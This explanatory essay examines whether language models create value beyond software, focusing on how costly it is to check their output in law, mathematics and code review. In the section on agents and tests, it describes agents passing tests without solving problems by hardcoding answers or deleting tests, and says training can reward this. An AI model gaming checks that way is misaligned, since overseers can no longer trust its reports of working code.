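# Can Large Language Models Create Economic Value Beyond Coding? The Problem of Checking Their Work

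## The claim that language models pay off only in software

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. People use them to write software, draft letters, summarise documents and research points of law. Some argue that the uses outside software are worth little, because software is the one large field where a machine can easily tell good work from bad.

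In October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the observation behind this claim with Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then led Tesla's work on self-driving cars. Companies that build language models sell them mainly as chat products and through an API, an interface that lets other firms' programs send text to the model and pay for the response. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel said that coding dominates API revenue. He found this odd because he thought a general system ought to take on small tasks from consultants, accountants and other office workers, but programmers were getting nearly all of the help.

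Karpathy thought code was the perfect first job for language models. Code is text, the internet holds a great deal of it, and programmers had already built tools for working on it. For example, an agent (a language model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, files or a code runner) can directly use a "diff", a display of exactly which lines have changed, but nobody has built the equivalent for slides.

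Patel doubted that this was the whole explanation, because the models also disappointed on tasks that involve only text. He had tried to get them to rewrite transcripts and pick out clips. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get them to write good flashcard prompts, giving them examples to copy, extra training and the ability to look things up, but was never satisfied with the cards. "I don't know what explains it," Patel said. Karpathy suggested that prose is less structured than code, but said he didn't have a very good answer.

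Neither of them mentioned how much work checking takes. Other people have given that answer to Patel's question, and it fits some of his own examples badly. Matuschak could presumably see within seconds that a flashcard was poor, so the problem was the quality of the card rather than the work of checking it. Others blamed the users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called it a "skill issue" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* and held that models could already do a large share of an accountant's work. A year later, many executives still expected office workers outside software engineering to need time to learn the newest tools, according to The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents*.

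### The argument in four premises

Verification means finding out whether an output is correct and fit for its purpose. Programmers have long automated part of it. A compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on an input whose right answer the programmer already knows and reports whether the result matches. These checks are automatic verification, meaning that a program does them without a person judging each output. When a person has to check an output, the time spent checking before anyone uses it is review time. A mistake that the reviewer misses and that reaches the people relying on the work is an escaped error.

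The argument then runs as follows.

1. Language models are wrong often enough that someone or something has to check what they produce.
2. In software, machines do the checking, quickly and at little cost.
3. In most other skilled work machines cannot do it, so a skilled person must.
4. That person's checking costs nearly as much as doing the work unaided.

Therefore language models create little economic value outside software.

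The companies that sell the models concede premise 1. Lefkowitz (2026), in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, collected the notices that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI print in small grey type in their chat products. OpenAI's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", and Lefkowitz asks how a user is supposed to know which info is important. Among the worst mistakes are hallucinations, statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or have no source, such as an invented court case. What counts as "often enough" depends on how much harm a mistake does. An error rate that is acceptable in a list of party ideas would be intolerable in a court filing.

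*Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (Willison, 2025), written by a programmer, makes the plainest case for premise 2. If a model invents a function that does not exist, running the code produces an error message, which the programmer can paste back to the model for correction. An agent that runs its own code will often do this unprompted. Readers of ordinary prose get no error message and have to rely on a critical eye and their own fact-checking. But Willison's main point is a warning to programmers that code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. In Willison's view, neither careful reading nor comprehensive tests will prove that code does the right thing, so a person has to try it out. Premise 2 therefore holds for mistakes that produce an error when the code runs, but is doubtful for the rest.

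The difficulty of checking AI's work also affects software. According to research summarised by MIT Sloan, AI has made work cheap to produce but not cheap to judge, which will limit the economic gains from even very capable systems. One illustration of the widening gap between production and checking is that the accuracy of AI tools on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year.

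Premise 3 rests on a technical reason and a professional one. The technical reason is that no program can tell whether a legal brief is sound. The professional reason is that lawyers must stand by the accuracy of whatever they produce. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* that they must therefore exhaustively verify anything that comes out of a model, especially as the model cannot tell whether its facts are true and does not show how it reached them. Better checking software would weaken the technical reason but leave much of the professional one in place, since courts and clients want a person who answers for the work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a study of when lawyers may rely on AI, treats the lawyer's certification as an accountability mechanism in addition to verification.

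The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which has the least evidence. The premise is stated most clearly for law, in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025), which proposes that every efficiency gain from AI will be met by a correspondingly greater need to verify by hand, leaving a net value to lawyers that is "often negligible". It reasons that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients, and the more checking matters. This explains why review should take substantial time, but not why review time should grow by about as much as drafting time shrinks, and Yuvaraj presents the claim as a hypothesis. A practising lawyer's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the claim lacks fresh, robust empirical evidence.

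*From Process to Evidence* lists five things a lawyer can do when checking takes a lot of work: (1) decline the task, (2) do it without the tool, (3) break it up and use the tool only on the parts that are easy to verify, (4) verify everything, even if that means redoing the work, or (5) verify what can be verified and accept some risk on the rest. Premise 4 describes the fourth option. The third and fifth are ways around it, but the third saves less work and the fifth lets through some errors, for which the lawyer may still be liable.

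*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which an analyst has to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings. Writing it by hand takes ninety minutes. With a model's draft, the analyst checks every figure against the filings, fixes two wrong ones and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The numbers are invented, but the situation is familiar, and premise 4 is false in it because the analyst checks everything and still saves more than half the time. Checking is quick because the right answers are in the filings. If the brief had been about whether one of the companies was a good investment, the analyst might have had to redo most of the thinking to know whether the draft was right, and the saving could have shrunk to almost nothing.

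So the premises support a weaker conclusion better than the one usually drawn from them. If checking by hand takes half as much effort as doing the work, software will lead and other fields will still gain. Patel's remark about revenue is compatible with both this outcome and the strong version of the claim, in which other fields gain next to nothing. The strong version is true only if premise 4 holds for most valuable work outside software and people actually do the checking, an assumption missing from the list. In Lijo's example, a second analyst reads the same draft, likes it, and finishes in six minutes with both wrong figures still in the text.

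### Three meanings of economic value

"Economic value" can mean at least three things in this debate. The narrowest is the time a tool saves on a single task, and even that is hard to measure. The second analyst finished far sooner, in six minutes. Lijo argues for counting time over the whole job, up to the point where someone uses the result, and for reporting it alongside the extra errors that got through. By that standard the second analyst has not saved any time yet, and has shifted twenty-eight minutes of work to whoever finds the mistakes.

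Value can also mean more output or profit for a firm, or higher productivity for an economy, usually measured as a country's output per hour of work. A gain on one task may not lead to either.

Suppose a law firm bills by the hour, and a contract that used to take a lawyer ten hours now takes six, including review. The client pays for six. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes a squeeze in which clients resist paying hourly rates for text that a model drafted, citing the American bar's rule that fees must be reasonable, so a firm's revenue per document falls while verification takes up most of the lawyer's time. If the firm finds no new work to fill the other four hours, it produces the same number of contracts with the same salaried staff for less money. National output per hour doesn't change either, because the number of contracts and the hours spent at the office are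 the same. The client receives the saving as a smaller bill. The share of a time saving that becomes extra output or profit for the whole firm is called pass-through, and here it is zero.

If more clients had been waiting, the same firm could have filled the four hours with paid work. The model and the work of checking its output are the same in both cases. Weak profits or flat national statistics alone are therefore poor evidence that a tool saves no time, and fast drafting doesn't necessarily make anyone richer.

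Patel's original observation measures none of the three. API revenue is what customers pay model makers, and a customer can get a lot of value from something cheap. The same caution applies to newer figures, such as the average of under $75 a month for non-coding users of Anthropic's business product, reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

If the claim were true, it would matter most at the national level. Karpathy's rough guess in the interview was that work a person could do entirely from home makes up 10% to 20% of the economy, which in the United States alone comes to a few trillion dollars. Mowshowitz also counts the desk work inside other jobs, and his rough guess is closer to 75%. Patel has since put information technology at 1% of the economy, with well-defined coding tasks a small fraction of that. A technology confined to those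 tasks could transform one profession but barely affect national accounts.

### Where the models stand in December 2026

The models have improved a great deal since that interview, inside and outside software, but they are still unreliable on ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tested them on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two newer releases named in its title, and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Both results support Premise 1.

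It is less clear that the models are still better at code than at other work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) scored recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law and finance, that the test's designers consider most valuable for advanced AI. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind largely because of progress in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. AI had just solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open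 questions, in 88 hours. He argues that AI research is similar because researchers can immediately measure whether a new method makes a model better at predicting text it has never seen.

Patel has not withdrawn his 2025 complaint. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he writes that models remain worse than people at almost everything, and that they reach or pass human level where there are plenty of "verifiable proxies", meaning measurable stand-ins for success. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but "can't be my video editor". The four premises concern a person deciding whether to trust an output. Patel's point concerns an earlier stage, training, where models improve fastest on tasks that a machine can score. On that view, Matuschak's flashcards look less puzzling, because a person could judge them in seconds but no program could score them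 by the thousand.

Patel's forecast depends on progress in checkable fields spreading to other fields. Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a fuzzy goal into something measurable. Patel replied that learning methods developed for one task carry over to others. He gave the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers invented to improve machine translation and which also works for images and much else. If he is right, error rates will fall in law and consulting too, and premise 1 will weaken first where mistakes do the least harm. Lawyers would still have to check the work, because their duty to do so does not depend on the error rate.

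## What makes an output easy or hard to verify

Premise 4, that checking an output takes nearly as much work as producing it, is true of some tasks and false of others. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a finished one takes only a minute or two to check, because the checker only has to look for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes and confirm that the printed clues are still in place. Researchers call this gap the asymmetry of verification. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei says he thinks it is becoming one of the most important ideas in AI, and gives examples ranging from tasks that are much easier to check than to do to tasks that are harder to check than to do.

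Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, since the obvious way to check is to add the numbers again. This isn't a problem for addition, because a computer does both instantly, but it becomes one when checking is expensive, as it is when a lawyer has to do it. A new diet is much harder to check than to invent. Anyone can make one up in a second (Wei's example is to eat only bison and broccoli), but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

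Wei also mentions an essay full of factual statements, which can take longer to fact-check than to write. This is weaker support for premise 4 than it looks, because Wei compares the checking with the writing alone. Premise 4 compares checking a draft with doing the whole job properly, including looking up the facts. If a model's draft gives a correct source for each of forty facts, checking those sources should take less time than finding them. If the draft gives no sources, or wrong ones, the checker has to search for them and most of the saving disappears.

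### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three

Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties.

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking any one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
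5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

A sudoku clearly has the first four properties. Whether the diet improves health is a matter of objective truth, but checking it is slow, and the results are noisy because people's health varies for many reasons besides what they eat. People can also improve these properties by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise, either of which makes a tedious check quick.

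Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives a shorter list of conditions. A task suits today's training methods if it is resettable (a new attempt can start from the beginning), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). Wei doesn't list resettability, which is often the condition that tasks outside software don't meet. A model can retry a programming exercise thousands of times from the same starting point, but a lawyer can't file thousands of versions of a brief in the same case to see which ones the judge prefers.

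Contracts are even harder to verify. Suppose a supply contract provides that "the buyer may cancel on thirty days' notice after the first year". Both sides find the clause clear and sign. Eleven months later the buyer gives notice, meaning to leave on the anniversary. The supplier replies that the buyer can't give notice until the first year is over, so the earliest exit is a month after the anniversary. Both readings are reasonable, and a court may have to choose between them. A lawyer can read the clause in seconds before signing, but checking it means predicting what could go wrong, and a lawyer who doesn't think of an early notice will miss the flaw. Most contracts never reach a dispute, so a lack of trouble is weak evidence that a clause is well drafted. By Wei's criteria, checking the clause is slow, hard to scale and noisy, and there is no objective truth until a judge rules.

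A picture for a birthday card fails Wei's first test, objective truth, because people disagree about what makes a good picture. Yet the person who asked for it can tell at a glance whether it will do, and when the checker is also the customer, other people's agreement hardly matters. A task can fail this test and still be very easy to check because Wei and Karpathy drew up their lists with training in mind, and a person deciding whether to use one output needs less than training does.

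### Verification for training and verification before use

Verification both supplies the signal a model learns from and lets someone judge whether a particular output is good enough to use.

The learning happens through reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. With contest mathematics, for example, the loop goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes out several attempts at solving it.
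2. A program compares the final answer of each attempt with the answer key and gives it a score, such as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so that attempts like the successful ones become slightly more likely and attempts like the failed ones slightly less.
4. The loop starts again with another problem and the adjusted model.

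No person reads the attempts. If each check took an hour of an expert's time instead of a fraction of a second, a company could afford only a tiny part of the practice. Wei concludes from this that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, a principle called "verifier's law", and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

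The law is a rule of thumb, since nobody has a scale for verifiability. Wei's main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify, and AI has so far solved them. But Wei also points out that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore shows that AI does well on tasks that are easy to check, but it includes too few hard-to-check tasks to show how badly AI does on them. Karpathy says a model can gain skill in two other ways. It can imitate examples of good work, which he considers a weaker method, or an ability it gained on checkable tasks can carry over to uncheckable ones, which he describes as "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed".

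The answer key that makes training possible is usually unavailable when someone uses the model. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, describes it as privileged information. Kim argues that without the key, checking the answer to a contest problem is almost as hard as solving the problem, because a bare final answer gives the checker so little to go on. Contest mathematics therefore provides an excellent training signal, but a student with a new problem and no key has only a poor way to check the model's answer before using it.

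The birthday picture and Andy Matuschak's flashcards have the opposite combination. Companies can pay people to rate outputs and train a second model to imitate the raters, but its scores then reflect the raters' mistakes and disagreements.

Software often has both kinds of check, so the two are easy to confuse. Premises 3 and 4 of the argument about economic value concern only the check before use, while verifier's law bears on premise 1. For example, training a model on thousands of old law exam questions with known answers might well reduce its legal mistakes. A lawyer would then find less to correct in the next brief it drafted, but checking the brief would be no quicker.

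Kim adds that even a task that is hard to verify as a whole may have parts that are easy to check. An agent writing a legal brief can look up whether a cited case exists, but not whether the argument will persuade a judge. By checking the easy parts as it works, the agent can hand over a draft with fewer mistakes.

For some problems, the check that guides the search for a solution is also the check a user would want at the end. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, produces many candidate solutions to a single problem, scores each with a program and builds on the best ones. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Few office tasks can be checked this way, because few come with a formula for scoring the result.

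### Verifiable, specifiable and measurable

A task is specifiable if somebody can write down the steps for doing it. Karpathy thinks this was the property to look for in the 1980s when predicting which jobs computers would take over, such as typing and bookkeeping. He calls hand-written programs "Software 1.0". Training a neural network, which he calls "Software 2.0", requires only a way to check whether it has succeeded. Nobody can write exact rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, but it is easy to check a program's guesses against photographs people have already labelled, which is enough to train a network to do it.

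"Measurable" is a looser word than "verifiable". A measurement attaches a number to an output, and the number may have little to do with the output's quality. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure that to the second and train a system to increase it, but watch time doesn't show whether viewers were glad they watched. Wei's requirement of low noise is meant to exclude such cases. It is the hardest of the five to confirm, because doing so requires an independent way of knowing what good work looks like. For example, a law firm could score briefs quickly and at scale by counting the cases they cite, but the briefs would get worse.

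### Machine-checked mathematics

Apart from ordinary software, mathematics is the field where automatic verification works best. The main tool is Lean, a programming language in which people and models can write proofs that a computer checks. The author first states the theorem in Lean's formal language, where every term has an exact definition, and then writes the proof. Lean translates the proof into a simpler language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, from theorems it has already accepted, or from a few axioms, the basic assumptions of the system. According to ammkrn, in *What is the kernel?*, the kernel is kept small so that nobody has to trust the large and complicated software around it. Nobody has to trust the author either, because the kernel rejects a proof with an invented step, whether a person or a model wrote it.

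A Lean proof can mislead other people or its own author. It can contain a gap marked with the word "sorry", which Lean permits so that people can work on one part at a time, and other proofs can then build on the unfinished one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* gives a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes such gaps. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends a stricter procedure for both. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and a tool called comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. The tool can also check the proof with several independently written kernels.

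Even then, Lean can't check whether the statement is the one its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there is always a larger prime, but writes "for every number n there is a prime" instead of "for every number n there is a prime larger than n". The first version is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof of it. Someone who understands the subject has to read the statement and all the definitions behind it, though this is far less work than reading the proof.

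This kind of checking used to take too much work for everyday use. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook into a machine-checkable form took forty hours. In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in a finite time, with a version in Lean alongside the written paper. Cook supposes that each of the paper's 166 pages takes twenty times the effort of a textbook page, which makes 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI needed 17 hours. The factor of twenty is a guess, and the comparison sets human labour against elapsed time for a system whose computing bill Cook doesn't count, but the saving is so large that neither point changes the conclusion. Cook now has AI write formal proofs to check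 his work for a blog post.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows how useful the check is. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein seemed to have proved it, but they withdrew their paper after a colleague found an apparently fatal flaw in one step (Aaronson, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*). The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) has now proved the conjecture with a system running an Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof during the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he has not yet understood the proof, but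 believes it because of the Lean certificate and because human experts have gone through it.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Until recently a mathematician could hardly produce a long, correct proof without understanding why it worked. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that AI has separated correctness from understanding. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can explain to each other and reuse. A Lean proof makes a result certain, but in their view a problem isn't really solved until it also has a proof people can understand.

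The results of autumn 2026 vary widely in this respect. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three of them by how well mathematicians have "digested" them. The first, on the equations for a fluid without friction, has a readable proof. The second removes the outside force from the Navier–Stokes result. Its paper has a clear general strategy but still needs to be written up properly. The third settles a famous conjecture about prime numbers and exists only as an enormous Lean file, from which mathematicians are still trying to extract the strategy. In October OpenAI released 372 results in one day. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, observed that some of them had Lean certificates and that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

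STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI tools let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* lists three worries: too many papers, too many mediocre ones, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. It doesn't list wrong proofs. Each author may now submit at most five papers, each with a video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work in person, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the public list has 1,665.

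So easy proof checking has left the reviewers with more work, because they still have to decide which results matter, and there are now twice as many results. The problem might be worse in a field without a proof checker, where reviewers would face the same increase and also have to look for mistakes.

A correct result may also have little commercial use. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already know well what their fluid simulations can and can't do, so a proof either way would interest them without radically changing how they work. Tao valued the problem for the new mathematics people would develop while working on it, and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. Cook sees a clearer return in practical uses of the same technique, such as proving that a company's security rules don't contradict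 each other, or that a smart contract (an agreement written as a program that carries it out) caps one side's liability at a certain sum. These are easier than research mathematics, but somebody must first write the requirement in exact terms, which is possible for a cap on liability but not for a promise to use "reasonable efforts".

### The Wentworth–Christiano dispute

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether checking work is generally easier than producing it. They care because many hope to hand much of their own research to AI and check the results. In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, to this question. As Wentworth understands him, Christiano thinks verifying solutions is easy in some general sense, so delegating work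 is a sound strategy.

Wentworth thinks the opposite. He expects that if he picked a random household object, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed that would have been worth the extra cost to fix. For example, a badly placed screen makes his neck sore hours later, and he doesn't see the connection. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. He expects that if AI did alignment research for people, the result would also be bad in ways they wouldn't notice.

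Several people objected that this misstates the claim. Christiano has sometimes said that "verification is easier than generation", which is weaker than saying that verification is easy. Checking whether a chair is comfortable takes much less work than building one, even if the sitter never discovers all its faults. By this standard, hidden faults in a refrigerator count against Christiano's claim only if designing a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them.

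Wentworth's side replies that the belief that checking is easier comes partly from NP, a famous class of problems that includes sudoku-like puzzles. Computer scientists define NP as the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, so the examples are biased toward problems that are easy to check. Choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term interests isn't in the class, because nobody can write down the test that a solution would have to pass. Critics answer that this is a different kind of problem and that the theory doesn't apply to it. Wentworth adds that he doesn't need most properties to be hard to verify, because a single property that people can't check is enough to block the plan if safety depends on it. He thinks the broader disagreement could in principle be tested by researching many things in depth, but that this would take a lot of work.

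The dispute matters less for economic value than for safety. Wentworth paid for the keyboard and the refrigerator, and still uses them. Buyers check what is easy to check, put up with some hidden faults, and are usually better off than if they had bought nothing. But if Wentworth is right, much of the work language models do outside software will be worse than it looks to the people who accept it. That would lower its value, especially where a single hidden fault is expensive, as in a contract.

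## How much of software work is checked automatically

According to premise 2, machines check software quickly and at little cost. In a professional team, code goes through several checks before and after customers start using it, and people do some of them. Following one small change through all the checks shows which mistakes machines catch and which they miss.

Suppose an online shop wants to give returning customers 10% off. A developer writes the code and saves it as one or more commits, which are small sets of edits, each with a short description. When the work seems finished, the developer opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the change and merge it into the main copy of the shop's code.

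### One change on its way to customers

The first check often comes from a type checker, a program that reads the code without running it and checks that each piece of data is the kind the code requires. If the developer passes a customer's name to a function that takes a price, the type checker flags the line within seconds. It won't flag a discount of 1% that should have been 10%, because both are numbers.

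Unit tests catch that mistake. Each one runs a small piece of code by itself. For example, a test might give the discount function a £200 order from a returning customer and expect £180 back. But a unit test covers only the cases somebody thought of. The shop might also send out £20 vouchers. The customer then pays £162 if the code subtracts the voucher before the 10% discount, and £160 if it subtracts the voucher afterwards. Without a test that includes a voucher, either version passes, and it's possible that nobody has decided which one the shop wants.

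Integration tests run several parts of the system together, such as the web page, the order database and the payment service. They would catch a page that shows £180 while the payment service charges £200. They are slower to run and harder to write than unit tests, and they have the same blind spot.

Next, a colleague reads the pull request and can find faults that the tests miss. For example, the developer may have copied a price calculation that already exists elsewhere in the code. This makes the code harder to maintain, because the next person to change one copy may leave the other out of date. The code may also be insecure. If it relies on data from the customer's browser to decide whether the customer is a returning one, anyone with a little technical skill can claim the discount. Scanning programs find some common security flaws, but finding this one requires knowing which information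 the shop can trust.

A wrong requirement is even harder to find. The marketing department may have meant people who had bought something in the past year, while the developer counted everyone with an account. The developer wrote the tests with the same misunderstanding, so they all pass, and a reviewer who wasn't at the meeting will probably miss it too.

Once the change is live, monitoring programs watch for crashes, slow pages and unusual numbers, and alert an engineer, who can often undo the change within minutes. By then some customers have already run into the fault. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail business called in a large group of engineers over outages that the company's AI coding agent may have helped to cause. Monitoring is good at finding outages, but an overly generous discount doesn't crash anything, so the shop may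 lose money for weeks before somebody in accounts notices.

Automatic checking works well when someone has written down what the code should do and a program can run the code to see whether it does. It works badly when the written expectation is missing or wrong, or when the fault will only matter later.

### What agents gain from tests

Tests are especially useful to agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the agent run by GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code. A developer assigns the agent an issue, a written description of a fault or a wanted feature. The agent starts up on a rented machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request for the developer to review.

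A coding agent can correct itself because a failed test produces a message with the expected result, the actual result and usually the place in the code where the failure occurred. The message is text, so the model can read it, change the code and run the test again. Each round takes a little computing time and none of the developer's. An agent that rereads its own draft of a letter to a client gets no such message and may repeat its original mistake.

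The agent can also pass a test without solving the problem. The crudest way is to write code that returns £180 whenever the order is £200. It could also loosen or delete the test, or fix only the case the test covers and leave the same fault elsewhere. Training by trial and error can encourage such shortcuts when attempts are scored by their test results, because a shortcut that passes gets the same score as a real solution. Tests can also reject correct solutions. In a discussion of faults in coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that developers often write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so a different solution that works just as well may fail.

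METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project (METR, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, on which a program marks each solution by running tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so a good deal of the disagreement between maintainers and tests is noise in human judgement. After adjusting for that, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

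Some of the refusals were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other changes passed the tests but broke something else or did not fix the issue. The tests were rarely too strict, at least on this sample. Maintainers looked at solutions that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue.

METR cautions that the agents had a single attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. It also thinks better instructions would have removed many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. On the other hand, the maintainers reviewed small changes (the human versions averaged about 17 lines), and METR asked them to ignore whether a change came with proper tests. Larger changes leave more room for faults that tests don't cover.

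### Review as the bottleneck

When agents write more code, people have more of it to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. They reached that goal in ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

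People reviewed more pull requests in total than before, but the company coped mostly by handing review to AI tools. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI review tools rose from 19% to 84%. These tools count as automatic verification because no person judges each output, but they are much less dependable than a compiler, which applies fixed rules. An AI reviewer gives an opinion, and it may share the misunderstanding of the AI that wrote the code.

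The researchers saw no damage from the thinner review. Engineers undid merged changes at about the same rate as before, and follow-up fixes did not become more common, so much of the old reviewing may have caught little. But these measures count only the faults that somebody noticed within the period, and code that is hard to maintain causes trouble slowly. The evidence on maintainability is unsettled. *A Few Pages of Markdown (2026)* cites several long-running studies that found lasting increases in complexity, maintenance burden and warnings from programs that scan code for suspicious patterns. He et al. cite a controlled experiment that found no such problems when other developers later worked on code written with AI help.

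It is also unclear whether AI reviewers reduce the work of human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of a large multinational, found that AI resolved low-level issues but added to the review burden and made reviews shallower. Developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up. Some researchers have nevertheless declared the end of code review, and companies including OpenAI have built systems that develop software with little or no human involvement.

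*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines whether the extra code makes a whole firm more productive. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because some took longer to get security and legal approval. The paper compares changes in each firm's work after adoption with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted the tools or never did. This comparison assumes that, without AI, work at both groups of firms would have changed in similar ways.

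Coding assistants, which suggest code as the developer works, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

Chen and Stratton then looked at two measures of finished work: tasks that teams completed and put into use, and whole features or projects. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks had not become bigger either, judging by a model's predictions of how long each would take an engineer. So pass-through to the firms' output was far from complete. Total employment did not change measurably, so the firms were not producing the same amount with far fewer people.

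The paper traces the shortfall for agents to code review. After adoption, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is the most direct evidence that the effort of checking holds back software too. The analysis was independent of Jellyfish, which reviewed the manuscript only to protect its confidential data. Jellyfish offered other reasons when discussing an earlier version that covered 500 companies. Firms may use AI for low-risk maintenance work, engineers may spend the time they save on more thorough testing, and the effects may take longer to appear.

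### Code written and software released

Eastwood's September 2026 article for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, described a separate study by Demirer and colleagues. They combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared their output. The effects of adoption shrank at almost every step from a line of code to a released product.

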